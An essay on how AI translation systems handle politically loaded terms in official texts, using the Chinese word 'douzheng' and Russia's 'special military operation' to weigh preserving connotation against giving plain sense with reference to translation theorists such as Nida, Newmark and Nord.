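# How AI translators should handle politically loaded terms in official texts

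## What makes a term in an official text politically loaded

Official texts are the speeches, communiqués, laws, reports and treaties that governments, ruling parties and international bodies publish in their own name. Most of their wording simply refers to things such as a budget, a border or a date. A word or phrase is politically loaded when it has a political charge beyond what it refers to. It may praise or blame, repeat a required formula, recall an old campaign, or stay vague so that nobody has to concede a point. Human translators have long had to decide how much of that charge to carry into another language. AI systems now make that decision for a very large public, few of whom can check the translation against the original.

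The Chinese word *douzheng* (斗争), usually translated as "struggle" or "fight", illustrates most of the difficulty. The Chinese Communist Party used it heavily under Mao Zedong and does so again today.

### The case of *douzheng*

Wiktionary's entry, under the traditional characters *鬥爭*, defines the noun as a struggle, a fight or a campaign against something. The verb can also mean to accuse and denounce someone at a meeting, especially a Communist one, a sense with no ready English equivalent. The international relations scholars Hall and Pu, in *Dare to Fight or Dare to Struggle*, define the word more fully as determined effort, in the face of adversity, to overcome obstacles and opposition. That fairly states the plain sense, but they add that it misses some of the word's ideological flavour.

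The political connotation of *douzheng* comes first from Marx. Global Voices' *Explaining the 20th Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022) traces the word's political use to translation, and the Chinese text of *The Communist Manifesto* uses it where the English has "class struggles". Mao applied the word much more broadly. Hall and Pu quote him on "armed struggle" in 1939 and on "ideational struggle" within the party in 1942. Mao's *Cast Away Illusions, Prepare for Struggle* (1949) used the word against United States policy a few weeks before he proclaimed the People's Republic.

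The Chinese word *douzheng* ("struggle") also came to name a form of political persecution. According to the Brookings essay *Douzheng*, Mao used ideological struggle to remove rivals, first in the Yan'an Rectification Movement of the 1940s and later in the "struggle sessions" of the Cultural Revolution (1966–76), where crowds denounced and humiliated supposed class enemies. David Bandurski writes in China Media Project's *The Party Is Struggling* (2019) that many Chinese readers still take the word as a warning of deep and possibly traumatic division.

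Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, has made the word central to official language again. Brookings counts 22 uses in his report to the party's twentieth congress in October 2022. Seven refer to a personal spirit of struggle, five to corruption, four to the military, three to the party's overall "great struggle", two to foreign interference and one to crime. The official English version of the report, Xi's *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), translates the word in at least seven different ways.

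| Chinese phrase, word for word | Official English in the 2022 report |
|---|---|
| 伟大斗争, "great *douzheng*" | "great struggle" |
| 敢于斗争、善于斗争, "dare to *douzheng*, be good at *douzheng*" | "the courage and ability to carry on our fight" |
| 反腐败斗争, "anti-corruption *douzheng*" | "battle against corruption", later "fight against corruption" |
| 扫黑除恶专项斗争, "special *douzheng*" against gangs | "campaigns" |
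| 军事斗争, "military *douzheng*" | "military work" |
| 斗争本领不强, "*douzheng* ability not strong" | lacking "the capacity to grapple with tough challenges" |
| 在斗争中, "in *douzheng*" | "throughout these endeavors" |

Someone who reads only the English cannot tell that the party used the same word, *douzheng*, for its generals, its police and its historical mission. Some of these translation choices were sensible. Hall and Pu point out that if "military *douzheng*" meant literal fighting, Xi would have been reporting a war against practically everyone. "Military work" avoids that implication but leaves out the word. In 2019 state media used both of the usual translations in a single English sentence. The China Project's *Xi Jinping channels Mao, calls on country to prepare for 'struggle'* quotes the report, in which Xi asks officials to "maintain a fighting spirit and strengthen their ability to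 struggle".

Outside China, the argument has centred on the slogan *ganyu douzheng* (敢于斗争), which can be translated as either "dare to fight" or "dare to struggle". A *Foreign Affairs* essay cited the first version as evidence that Xi says he is preparing for war. Hall and Pu object that "fight" makes an English reader think of combat, while "struggle", though it sounds contrived, keeps the link to decades of party jargon. The journalist Tsui (2023), in *How a challenging translation may be heightening US-China tensions*, reported that the competing readings might be adding to friction between China and Western powers. Zhu and Zhao argue in *The Semantic Transformation of Chinese Political Discourse "Dou Zheng"* that both words suggest violent confrontation in English, whereas the Chinese term now covers much more. The party's own translators chose "fight" for the slogan in 2022, so the belligerent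 tone did not come only from foreign journalists.

### Plain sense, connotation and allusion

The plain sense of a term is what it refers to or asserts, without its political charge. For example, the party's communiqué of 29 October 2026, published by Xinhua as *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), contains the phrase 将反腐败斗争进行到底. Its plain sense is that the party will keep acting against corruption until the job is done.

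A term's connotations are the attitudes and associations it carries for its original readers. Here, they are resolve, severity, and the presence of an enemy.

An allusion is an unstated reference to an earlier text, event or slogan that informed readers recognise. In April 1977 a headline in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for the "great struggle" to expose the Gang of Four, the radical allies of Mao whom the new leadership had arrested the previous autumn. The headline, which China Media Project reproduces, ends with the same words as the 2026 phrase, 斗争进行到底. Readers who remember the older line may well recognise it in the newer one, but the wording alone cannot show whether the drafters intended that. The official English in Xinhua's *CPC advances Party self-governance with resolute anti-graft efforts* (2026), "carrying this fight through to the end", conveys the resolve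 but gives no hint of any earlier use.

Connotation comes in degrees, so a translator can often find an English word of roughly the right severity. But an allusion depends on the reader knowing a particular text or event. Readers who don't know it need an explanation, because no synonym will convey the reference.

### Six kinds of load

Political charge can enter a text in several ways. Six of them are worth keeping apart, because each causes a translator a different problem.

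- Evaluative wording builds approval or blame into the reference itself. The 2022 congress report refers to outside involvement in Taiwan affairs as "gross provocations".
- A set phrase (in Chinese, *tifa*) is a fixed formula that a state or party requires in official writing. Xi's "Four Greats" are an example: great struggle, great project, great cause and great dream.
- Allusion, as above, relies on what the reader already knows. The 2022 report announces a "second answer" to the problem of dynasties rising and falling, and leaves unstated the first answer, which Mao gave in 1945.
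- A euphemism substitutes a mild expression for a harsh or embarrassing one. After 2001 the United States government called methods that included waterboarding "enhanced interrogation".
- A disputed name commits the writer to one side of a quarrel. Britain's "Falkland Islands" are Argentina's "Islas Malvinas".
- Deliberate ambiguity is wording that drafters leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 the United States "acknowledges" a Chinese position on Taiwan without saying that it agrees.

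One term can belong to several kinds. The 2022 report uses the usual Chinese name for the Korean War, 抗美援朝, which means "resist America, aid Korea". This is both a set phrase and a disputed name, since few Americans or South Koreans would accept it as a description of the war. The translators added "aggression" in the official English, "to resist US aggression and aid Korea", which makes the name more evaluative than it is in Chinese. In the same document they turned "military *douzheng*" into "military work", so official translations can make a term more loaded or less loaded.

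*Douzheng* ("struggle") is also loaded in several ways. It is evaluative, because in party usage the people who struggle are in the right. It forms part of several set phrases, and it can allude to Mao. Hall and Pu also find ambiguity in "dare to struggle", but a word can be broad without being deliberately ambiguous. Deliberate ambiguity requires sides that disagree about the text and drafters who leave it vague to suit them, and a slogan that a party addresses to its own members doesn't obviously involve either.

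### Different readers, different years

A term's political load can change over time, sometimes quickly. China Media Project searched *People's Daily* for articles containing "great struggle" (伟大斗争) from 1976 onward. On 1 October 1976, a headline used the phrase for the campaign against Deng Xiaoping, the future leader. By the following April, the paper was using it against the Gang of Four, who had been among Deng's chief opponents. The phrase nearly disappeared as economic reform got under way, appearing in an average of 7.5 articles a year between 1980 and 2011. It appeared in 13 articles in 2012 and 374 in 2017.

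An official who wrote "great struggle" in 1995 was therefore using the language of a period the party had repudiated, while one who wrote it in 2017 was following current usage. A translator who gave both the same English would miss the difference. These counts of use don't measure how readers reacted, though, and a phrase's connotation can vary among the original readers of a party document. Constant repetition may have made "great struggle" routine for a young official while it remained painful for someone whose parents went through a struggle session.

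Hall and Pu observe that native speakers of Chinese would rarely say *ganyu douzheng* in conversation, so they immediately recognise it as a slogan. The English translation, "dare to fight", is ordinary language. A reader in London or Washington may therefore take it for a new personal instruction from Xi and miss that it is a party formula, which a reader in Beijing would recognise.

### Technical terms and ordinary idioms

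Many difficult terms in official texts are not politically loaded. The 2022 report gives figures for 国内生产总值, which is "GDP" in the English version. Economists in both languages use the same definition, so a translation of the term is either correct or incorrect. Even critics of the party who dispute the figures would translate the term the same way.

Idioms cause a different problem. The same report warns against 刻舟求剑, literally "notching the boat to find the sword". The phrase comes from a story about a man who drops his sword from a moving boat and marks the hull where it fell in. In the official English translation, the party promises never to "act blindly without assessing how conditions have evolved". Losing the image makes the sentence duller but doesn't change its political meaning, and an opponent of the party could use the same idiom against it.

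As a rough test, these cases suggest that a term is politically loaded if an informed reader of the original would notice that a neutral paraphrase had lost political meaning. Paraphrasing GDP loses nothing, paraphrasing the boat and the sword loses colour, and paraphrasing *douzheng* loses its links to Marx, Mao and the slogan. The test is harder to apply to ordinary idioms, which can become loaded once a government adopts them. "Tigers" and "flies" are easily understood images for powerful and petty offenders, but they have become party labels in China's anti-corruption campaign. Xinhua's English report of October 2026 puts both in quotation marks and explains them as high-ranking and lower-level officials.

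### How a language model translates

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text in many languages, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Some of that text consists of documents paired with their translations. A typical example is the bilingual congress report, which a Beijing city government website carries paragraph by paragraph in Chinese and English. Some developers add a further round of training on translation pairs alone. Developers then use post-training to shape the model's manner, preferences and refusals. People or other models write or rate sample answers, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

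When someone asks for a translation, the model receives an instruction *c* and a source text *x*. It writes the target text *y* one token at a time, and each choice depends on the instruction, the source text and everything it has written so far:

P(y | x, c) = P(y₁ | x, c) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, c) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, c)

No factor in that product represents political charge. When the model reaches *douzheng*, "fight", "struggle", "campaign" and "efforts" all have some probability, and it picks a likely one. The paired texts don't give it a single translation to learn, as the seven official renderings show. Post-training may have made the model more likely to produce smooth modern prose. The instruction can also change the probabilities if it mentions how to handle loaded terms.

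Earlier translation systems could only translate. The statistical systems of the 1990s and 2000s relied on counts of which phrases matched in paired sentences. The neural systems that replaced them from about 2016 also learned from sentence pairs, but used a single network. Both usually worked one sentence at a time and took no instructions. A user who pasted in a communiqué got one rendering and could not ask for a more literal version or a translator's note (an explanation set apart from the translation and marked as the translator's own). A general-purpose model can read the whole document, keep the slogans literal on request and explain what it did. It can also paraphrase freely or decline the task.

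Professional translators have an equivalent of the instruction, called the brief, which states the purpose of the translation, where it will appear and who will read it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) notes that many users of machine translation may not realise that a brief matters. It cites estimates that machine translation had more than a billion users in 2021 and that 99.97% of its users are not professional translators. General-purpose models add a complication because they can translate out of sight, as part of another task. Someone who asks for an English summary of a Chinese communiqué may never see a translation to compare with the original.

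A bad choice of term may also read well. Research that Carpuat and colleagues review found that awkward or unreadable output lowers people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can mislead them more. "Military work" is good English, so nothing about it would prompt a reader to wonder whether the Chinese text used a stronger word.

A translator's note could explain *douzheng* in two sentences, but a headline, subtitle or one-line summary has no room for a note, so the translator has to choose. "Struggle" keeps the term's connection to Marx and Mao but may puzzle or alarm the reader, while "efforts" is easy to read but loses that connection. The issuing government has its own preferred English, the developer has trained certain habits into the model, and the person asking may have a purpose that neither of them foresaw. When a few words cannot convey both the plain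 meaning and the political one, which should the translator keep, and who should decide?

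## Preserving the connotation or giving the plain sense

Translators debated this choice long before machine translation, mostly with the Bible and literature in mind. Scholars have given the two sides several pairs of names, which overlap but differ in whether a translator should preserve the wording, the effect on readers, or the purpose of the text. Political slogans fit all of these pairs awkwardly, because a slogan's wording is a large part of its effect and its purpose.

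### Matching the wording or matching the effect

The best-known distinction is between formal and dynamic equivalence, which the American linguist Eugene Nida, who advised Bible translators, drew in *Principles of Correspondence* (1964). A translator who aims at formal equivalence matches the source text in form as well as content. The translator renders nouns as nouns, keeps sentences whole, translates idioms more or less literally, and always uses the same English word for the same foreign word, a practice Nida calls concordance. A translator who aims at dynamic equivalence tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had.

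Nida's example comes from the letter to the Romans, in which Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and probably adds a footnote explaining that this was a common greeting in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips's dynamic translation has "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

Nida's dynamic equivalence requires more than giving the plain sense, though people often equate the two. He thought meaning should come before style when they conflict, but he also required a dynamic translation to have an emotional tone that reflects the author's point of view, including any sarcasm or irony. Translating "military *douzheng*" as "military work" would probably not meet that requirement. Nida also accepted formal translations, which he called "often perfectly valid" for certain messages and audiences.

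Bible translators often reasoned that because the New Testament was in the Greek of the man in the street, a translation should speak to the man in the street too. Nida replied that many of its messages were for the man in the congregation, who could follow expressions such as *Maranatha* that an outsider could not. A Communist Party congress report also has an audience of insiders. Officials who have sat through years of study sessions know what "dare to *douzheng*" means, and a newspaper reader in London cannot respond to it as they do.

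According to Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, the British scholar Peter Newmark thought the success of equivalent effect "illusory". Nobody translating Homer today can hope to affect readers as the poem affected listeners in ancient Greece. Newmark proposed distinguishing instead between communicative translation, which still tries to come close to the original effect, and semantic translation, which tries to give "the exact contextual meaning of the original" as closely as the grammar and vocabulary of the new language allow. Semantic translation tends to be awkward and detailed, while communicative translation is smooth and conventional. For a sign that reads *chien méchant*, literally "bad dog", Newmark wanted the communicative "beware of the dog!" because the sign is meant to warn people.

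Newmark's advice on political texts conflicts when a text is both an important statement and propaganda. In Munday's summary, semantic translation, which stays close to the original, suits any important political statement. The Open University's *4.3 Semantic vs communicative translation part 3* notes that Newmark assigned propaganda to communicative translation, and that his example of a statement to translate closely was Charles de Gaulle's broadcast of 18 June 1940. That broadcast, which called on the French to keep fighting, was both important and propaganda in the ordinary sense, as is a congress report. Newmark also has a broad category of authoritative statements, which according to Klabal (2023) includes legal and administrative texts. Putting the broadcast and the report in that category would mean translating them closely, but only because of who issued them.

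### Starting from the purpose

The German scholars Katharina Reiß and Hans Vermeer, by contrast, argue in their general theory that a translation's purpose, which they call the *skopos*, from the Greek, determines how to translate a text and even whether to translate it. On their account, a translation offers readers information about what an earlier text offered to other readers, so its wording doesn't automatically have to follow the source text. For example, a translator would keep a German obituary's elaborate phrasing if English readers want to see what German obituaries are like, but would write the kind of notice that British newspapers print if they need to know that someone has died.

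This theory doesn't favour free translation as such. The University of Mainz's *Students report* (2018) records Vermeer's view that one text can have many purposes, and therefore many translations, and that imitating the source text can itself be the purpose. In a political example from Reiß and Vermeer, someone who translates a German campaign speech into English will normally aim to show how German politicians persuade people, and the English version isn't expected to win votes.

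Christiane Nord, another German scholar of this school, built on that idea in *A functional typology of translations* (2018), which distinguishes documentary from instrumental translation. A documentary translation shows readers how the original sender addressed an audience in another culture. An instrumental translation, such as a translated operating manual, lets the sender communicate with new readers directly, and they need not notice that it is a translation. Nord observes that newspapers often translate foreign politicians' words fairly literally, which is a documentary practice.

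Nord shows how a few words of attribution can help or confuse readers. A German tourist text about food in Munich opens with the proverb *Liebe geht durch den Magen*, "love goes through the stomach". The French translation calls it "a German proverb", while the Spanish and Portuguese translations call it a well-known saying, which puzzles readers who have never heard it. Attribution also works for slogans. A translator who writes "in the party's phrase, 'dare to struggle'" tells English readers that the words are a formula, which every Chinese official already knows.

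If purpose governs everything, a client with a bad purpose can apparently demand a bad translation. Anthony Pym complained that the theory produces "mercenary experts". Nord (2007), in *Function plus Loyalty*, quotes the complaint and answers it with a principle of loyalty, which makes translators responsible to the author, the client and the readers. None of the three should find that the translator has betrayed them. Loyalty differs from the older idea of fidelity, which is a resemblance between two texts. A loyal translator may depart from the wording but must not reverse the author's intentions. Readers also have expectations about what a translation is, and a translator who intends to break those expectations must tell readers and explain why.

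### Translation as a political act

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and theorist, distrusts smooth translations on political grounds. He calls it domestication when a translator fits a foreign text to the values and habits of its new readers, and foreignisation when the translator leaves its foreignness visible. Munday explains that Venuti wants a resistant style that will "send the reader abroad" and counter the dominance of English-language culture. In *How to Read Translation*, Venuti adds that readers can see what a translation has lost only by comparing it with the original, which most never do. Fluent English gives them the illusion of reading the original.

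Venuti was mainly concerned with literature, and with English-speaking readers who are too comfortable. Strange wording may affect readers differently in a rival power's communiqué. A reader who already distrusts Beijing may take an odd phrase as one more reason for distrust and learn nothing about the limits of English.

In *Translation and Conflict* (2006), Mona Baker rejected the idea that translators can be neutral between two languages. She argued that people act on the narratives they believe, and that translators strengthen or weaken those narratives by reframing what they translate. They do this through the labels they choose for people, places and events, what they select or leave out, the time and place in which they set an old text, and how they position the participants in relation to each other. Someone who translates only a government's most warlike speeches, for example, can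 mislead readers even if every sentence is accurate.

If Baker is right, no translation of a loaded term is neutral, but some may still be better than others. Attributing a label to its author is different from adopting it as the translator, and much of the practical dispute is about that difference.

### One sentence, four translations

The 2022 congress report includes the instruction 全党同志务必……敢于斗争、善于斗争, or, word for word, "all party comrades must ... dare to *douzheng*, be good at *douzheng*". The omitted words include two earlier uses of 务必, an emphatic word for "must". These make the sentence an allusion as well as a slogan, because Mao used 务必 twice in a famous passage of March 1949, when he warned the party against arrogance and soft living as it prepared to govern. Four of the approaches might produce the following translations.

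| Approach | English |
|---|---|
| Formal equivalence | "All Party comrades must dare to struggle and be good at struggling." |
| Dynamic equivalence | "Comrades, we must never shrink from a fight, and we must know how to win one." |
| Documentary translation with a translator's note | "All Party comrades must dare to struggle and be good at struggling." Note: "A party slogan. *Douzheng* ('struggle') was Mao's term for class struggle and now also covers corruption, diplomacy and hard work. The full sentence has 'must' three times, which recalls a speech of his from 1949." |
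| Instrumental translation for a foreign firm with party members on its staff | "Party members should face up to difficulties and opposition, and handle them skilfully." |

A translator following Venuti might leave *douzheng* in Chinese and let the reader stumble on it.

The dynamic version is the most belligerent of the four. It is meant to rouse English readers as the Chinese might rouse a loyal official, and it adds the idea of winning, which the Chinese sentence doesn't contain. But if most officials now hear the slogan as routine, equivalent effect requires an equally routine English version, such as "Comrades, let us all rise to the challenge." Translators cannot use the principle to choose between the two until they know how the original readers responded, and Nida himself admitted that they are not always sure of that.

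The formal and documentary versions use the same sentence and differ only in the note. Without the note, an English reader cannot tell that the words are a party slogan or that they echo Mao. The firm's version is easy to use and would serve a manager well, but it would be a poor basis for a newspaper article about what Xi told his party.

### The argument for keeping the charge

People who want translators to preserve the political charge usually rely on three premises.

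1. Readers use official texts to work out what a government intends.
2. Charged wording is evidence of those intentions.
3. A plain translation hides the evidence.

Some readers use official texts to infer intentions. The *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted "dare to fight" to show what Xi was preparing for, and diplomats, journalists and investors read the same documents in the same way. Other readers want practical information, such as an exporter who opens a customs notice to find the new tariff code. But slogans are more common in speeches and congress reports than in customs notices, and people who read a congress report from abroad are mostly looking for signals, so this exception limits the argument less than it seems to.

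Whether charged wording is good evidence is a harder question, and a little probability theory helps. Suppose a reader wonders whether a government is planning a crackdown. The reader has some initial estimate and then meets a phrase. By Bayes' rule, the odds change as follows:

new odds of a crackdown = old odds × P(phrase | crackdown) / P(phrase | no crackdown)

The fraction on the right measures how strongly the phrase points to a coming crackdown. The phrase is strong evidence if drafters use it much more often before a crackdown than at other times, but if they use it about as often whatever the government is planning, the fraction is close to 1 and the phrase is almost no evidence.

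Many set phrases are routine. Suppose, using invented figures, that drafters include "struggle" in 95 of 100 speeches before a crackdown and in 90 of 100 other speeches. A reader who put the chance of a crackdown at 20% before seeing the word should then raise it to about 21%. On those figures, critics who say that formulas tell outsiders very little are right about any single appearance of the word.

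On the same figures, drafters leave the word out of 5 speeches in 100 before a crackdown and 10 in 100 otherwise, so its absence should halve the odds of a crackdown and lower the estimate from 20% to about 11%. Omitting a formula that everyone repeats can therefore be more informative than using it. A rise in use can also be informative: the surge of "great struggle" in *People's Daily* between 2012 and 2017 is good evidence that the party's language had changed, though no single article would have shown it.

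Readers can only notice such changes if the translator uses the same English for the same formula. Nida similarly says that a reader of Plato's *Dialogues* in English may prefer rigid consistency in the key terms, because it shows how Plato used certain words to build his system. This supports keeping the term recognisable, a narrower aim than preserving its connotation, even if no English word has the right associations.

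A plain translation hides evidence when it stands alone, as "military work" does in the official English. If the translator adds a note or puts the Chinese word in brackets, readers get both a fluent sentence and the evidence.

A literal translation can also mislead readers badly about the evidence, even when every word of it is defensible. English-speaking leaders don't normally tell their parties to "dare to fight", so readers who judge the phrase by their own politicians may suppose that a leader is four times as likely to use it before a confrontation as at other times. The formula would then raise their estimate of the chance of a confrontation from 20% to 50%, although the original Chinese barely justified a change. This example puts numbers on the mistake that Hall and Pu worry about.

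Literal translation can also make a state sound stranger or more menacing than it sounds at home. In *Translation as an Instrument of Linguistic, Cultural and Literary Criticism*, Newmark (1991) describes listening to a close translation of a 1948 meeting of Soviet composers. Speakers called Shostakovich and others traitors and accused them of "spitting in the face of the noble proletariat". Newmark concedes that this may have sounded different to many Soviet listeners at the time, but he thinks close translation is useful here because it removes the tradition that made the text sound normal and exposes it to common sense.

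He is right about that meeting. The accusations were dangerous to the people accused, even though the phrases were familiar, and a translator who toned them down for foreign listeners would have concealed the danger. But he makes the same case against Michel Foucault. He thinks translation into English reveals that Foucault's abstractions are vague, and an admirer could fairly answer that English readers lack the background. Strangeness in translation can come from the text or from the reader's ignorance, and readers can't tell which from the literal words. For *douzheng* it comes from both. The word has a violent history that a foreigner ought to know about, but it is now used so broadly that most instances are undramatic.

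The argument for preserving a term's connotation therefore still holds, but it needs modifying. Foreign readers who want to judge a government's intentions need to know which term it used and whether that term is a stock phrase. A literal translation shows them the term but seldom shows whether it is a stock phrase.

### The argument for plain sense

Those who prefer the plain sense have three premises of their own.

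1. People ask for a translation because they want to understand.
2. Connotations don't survive word-for-word transfer.
3. A translator who repeats slogans helps to spread them.

Nida's *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations* (1964) gives some support to the premise about understanding. Its first criterion is efficiency, meaning that readers should take in as much as possible with as little effort as possible. A page of "struggle", "great struggle" and "ideational struggle" does badly on that measure. But Nida's other criteria are comprehension of intent and equivalence of response, and a reader who doesn't know that the party chose a Maoist word has missed some of the intent. The plain sense is enough if "understanding" means knowing what the text tells people to do, but it may not be enough if it means knowing what the party was doing when it wrote the text.

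Nord's work on the New Testament strongly supports the premise about connotations. Nord and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, published a German translation in 1999 and had to translate the Greek word *porneia*, which can mean prostitution, adultery, incest, marriage to a gentile and several other things, depending on the passage. English Bibles traditionally use "fornication" and German ones *Unzucht*, and dictionaries support both. Nord points out that readers now react to the two words quite differently. "Fornication" means sex outside marriage, so an English reader may find Paul old-fashioned. *Unzucht* is an obsolete legal term that suggests practices such as sodomy, so a German reader agrees with Paul and sees no need to change anything. Translators rendered the Greek word faithfully in both languages, but neither translation produces the reaction Paul wanted.

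"Struggle" has the same problem. In English it can suggest someone who is failing to cope, and few people will think of a crowd denouncing a teacher. But the example of *porneia* doesn't favour plain sense over charged wording. The Good News Bible rendered Paul's appeals as general calls to avoid indecent and immoral things, and Nord found that this left almost nothing of them. She and Berger chose different words for different passages, some of them pointedly modern, such as "sex scandal", and explained the policy in a preface. One reviewer still called the modernisation completely idiotic.

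Plain words have connotations too, so a translator who drops the original term's associations replaces them with others. "Military work" suggests offices and budgets, and "efforts" suggests goodwill. The new associations are usually pleasant because ordinary official English sounds pleasant, so the plain version often makes a government sound more reasonable than its own words do.

The worry about spreading slogans has some support in psychology. Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. But the experiments mostly tested statements, and "dare to struggle" asserts almost nothing. The worry is more serious for names and euphemisms, which build a claim into a noun. Anyone who uses "enhanced interrogation" in their own voice accepts the claim that the methods were interrogation and had been improved.

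A translator can often preserve a loaded term without endorsing it by attributing it, either with quotation marks or with a phrase such as "what the government calls". But quotation marks around a single word often read as a sneer, and a translator who puts them around every loaded term ends up arguing with the author. A translator who uses them only for governments they dislike adds their own political bias.

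Whether a literal translation spreads a government's propaganda also depends on the kind of term. If the official wording is a euphemism, a literal translation repeats the government's flattering description, which a plainer word would expose. But when the wording is harsh, as *douzheng* can be, the literal translation shows the harshness and a plainer word hides it. To avoid doing propaganda for a state, translators would therefore have to translate euphemisms plainly and threats literally, always choosing the less flattering version. That may be good journalism in some cases, but it isn't a rule for translating, because the wording then depends on what the translator thinks of the government.

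### Letting the reader's purpose decide

Purpose-based theories suggest that the choice between preserving the connotation and giving the plain sense depends on what the translation is for. A firm with party members on its staff needs to know what the text instructs, while a historian needs the loaded term itself. An intelligence analyst needs the term, its history and a warning when it changes. Nord, in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, says the translator's first job is to learn the translation's purpose from the brief and then judge whether the aims of the source text can work for its new readers at all.

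Most official texts cannot work on foreign readers as they do on their original audience. Xi's sentence urges Chinese party members to act, but most English readers aren't party members, so they can only learn what members are being urged to do. Nord recommends documentary translation when the gap between audiences is this wide, because it avoids giving new readers the illusion that the text is addressed to them. Governments sometimes want to address foreigners, and then they publish an official instrumental translation, with the wording adjusted to please. An independent translator has no duty to persuade readers.

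A translation's purpose can also be bad. A campaign may want the most alarming version of a speech, and an embassy the most soothing. Nord's loyalty principle rules out versions that reverse the author's intentions or mislead readers about what kind of translation they have. It is less effective against exaggeration that stops short of reversal. "Never shrink from a fight" doesn't reverse Xi's intention, and a reader might even think it captures that intention. The disclosure requirement helps more, because a translator who has to write "free translation, with the tone heightened for effect" loses most of the incentive to heighten it.

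A machine translator, however, usually has no brief. Carpuat and colleagues describe a standard division of uses into getting the gist of a foreign text, publishing a translation for others, and holding a conversation. A person who pastes a communiqué into a chatbot could be doing either of the first two. The translation may also reach people with other aims, as when an article quotes a gist that someone requested for private reading.

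If the aim is to avoid mistakes that readers can't correct, the best default for a loaded term in an official text is a close translation with a brief explanation of what kind of term it is. A reader who only wanted the gist loses a few seconds on "struggle" and its explanation. The translator could instead give the plain sense, since the most common purpose is probably quick understanding, but a reader who wanted the party's own term and gets "efforts" won't know that anything is missing. Leaving a close translation such as "dare to fight" unexplained also risks a misreading that is hard to correct, because the reader has no reason to doubt it. The rest of the document can be in natural English.

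Readers' expectations support the same conclusion. Nord argues that a translator must not deceive users by breaking their conventions without telling them. Newspaper readers are used to fairly literal quotations from foreign politicians, so most will assume that words in quotation marks are close to what the politician said. A translator who paraphrases inside the quotation marks without saying so breaks that convention.

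The default leaves open at least one disagreement, over how to translate vague wording. Newmark thinks that when a passage is so abstract that it could mean anything or nothing, the translator should translate it literally and let the reader decide. Nord did the opposite when translating the Bible. She argues that lay readers cannot choose between interpretations of a Greek sentence, so loyalty to them calls for one clear reading, provided that the translator discloses and justifies the choice, for instance in a footnote. Nord had a New Testament scholar as co-translator and good grounds for many of her choices. Someone translating "dare to *douzheng*" on the day of the speech has no comparable basis for deciding whether Xi meant combat. Newmark's advice is safer in that case, and even more so when the drafters were vague on purpose.

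An AI translator can also offer more than one version. Carpuat and colleagues cite several studies in which people understood machine-translated text better when they saw the output of more than one system. The studies weren't about political language, but the benefit should carry over, because someone who sees "dare to fight" next to "dare to struggle" learns that the English wording was a choice.

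### "Special military operation"

On 24 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced a *spetsialnaya voyennaya operatsiya* in Ukraine. Russian forces invaded the same day from several directions. Officials soon turned the euphemism into a set phrase. On 26 February the Russian media regulator ordered news outlets to remove reports that called the events an attack, an invasion or a declaration of war. In early March a new law made spreading what the authorities considered false information about the armed forces punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

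"Special", "military" and "operation" closely match the Russian words. Putin did not use *voyna*, the ordinary Russian word for war, for what he was announcing, yet what Russia began that day was a war by any normal use of the word. Should a translator write "war"?

A term's plain sense covers both what it refers to and how it describes that thing. In most official language the two go together, but in loaded terms they can differ. "Special military operation" refers to the war in Ukraine but describes it as limited, specialised and something less than war. Replacing it with "war" keeps the reference and reverses the description. The new sentence describes events in Ukraine more accurately but represents Putin less accurately, because he deliberately avoided the word. Using "war" in a version of his speech therefore corrects it rather than translating it, even though the correction is true.

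One argument for preserving a term's connotation is that replacing it with the plain sense can destroy evidence of how officials use it. When Putin publicly called the conflict a war in December 2022, listeners noticed because he had avoided the word for ten months. In his address to parliament in February 2023, he said that the West had started the war and that Russia was using force to stop it, while still describing Russia's own action as a special military operation. If a translator changes every "operation" to "war", the speech stops making sense, because its argument depends on using the two words for different things. In March 2024, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that what had begun as a special military operation had become a war for Russia once the West took part on Ukraine's side, a change that English readers can see only if the translation keeps both terms.

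Translating the official name as "war" replaces the government's description with the translator's. The plain-sense argument for doing so has some force, since a reader who knows nothing about 2022 might take the official name to mean a commando raid, and repeating it constantly could make the invasion sound smaller than it was. But even Nida, who might be expected to support plain language, insists that a dynamic translation must reflect the meaning and intent of the source, and Putin's intent was to deny that this was a war. A neutral substitute such as "military campaign" is less blunt but has the same fault.

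Newmark thought translators had a duty to human rights and should either refuse an objectionable commission or make their objection plain to readers. For authoritative texts, he still wanted offensive wording reproduced accurately, with the criticism in a preface, a footnote or a bracketed "sic". For example, in a phrase about land that Israel "conquered" in 1967, he would keep the verb and write "(sic)" after it. Translators can go about that far, he says, because they are "not licensed to engage in a polemic with their text". A translator applying his method to Putin's speech would keep "special military operation" in the sentence and add a note outside it: "The Russian government's term for its invasion of Ukraine."

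The United Nations General Assembly did much the same in its resolution of 2 March 2022. It condemned Russia's declaration of a "special military operation", in quotation marks, and deplored in its own words Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Readers can therefore distinguish Russia's term for its action from the Assembly's.

If the reader's purpose decides, "war" is the right word in many texts that aren't translations. A news summary can state that Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The writer is describing the event in their own words, and the sentence is true. Philosophers would call this a *de re* report, one that picks out the thing a person spoke about without claiming to use their description of it. But most people will take "Putin said that he was starting a war" to report how he described his decision, and it is false. Language models that translate and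 summarise in a single step can easily switch from one kind of sentence to the other, since both look like ordinary reporting.

Baker might object that "special military operation" is a framing, and that a translator who keeps it takes part in the Russian narrative. That is true when the translator uses the phrase in a headline or summary without quotation marks or attribution, but much less so in an attributed quotation, where the reader knows whose framing it is.

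A simple check is to reverse the politics. Ukrainian officials call the events of February 2022 a full-scale invasion. If a translation system in Moscow rendered that phrase into Russian as "special military operation", few people outside the Russian government would accept this as a translation, even if the system's developers sincerely believed the Russian term was accurate. Readers who object because Ukrainian officials didn't say that have the same reason to object when a system translates Putin's "special military operation" as "war". Unlike the Russian term, "war" is accurate, which is a good reason to add a note saying so.

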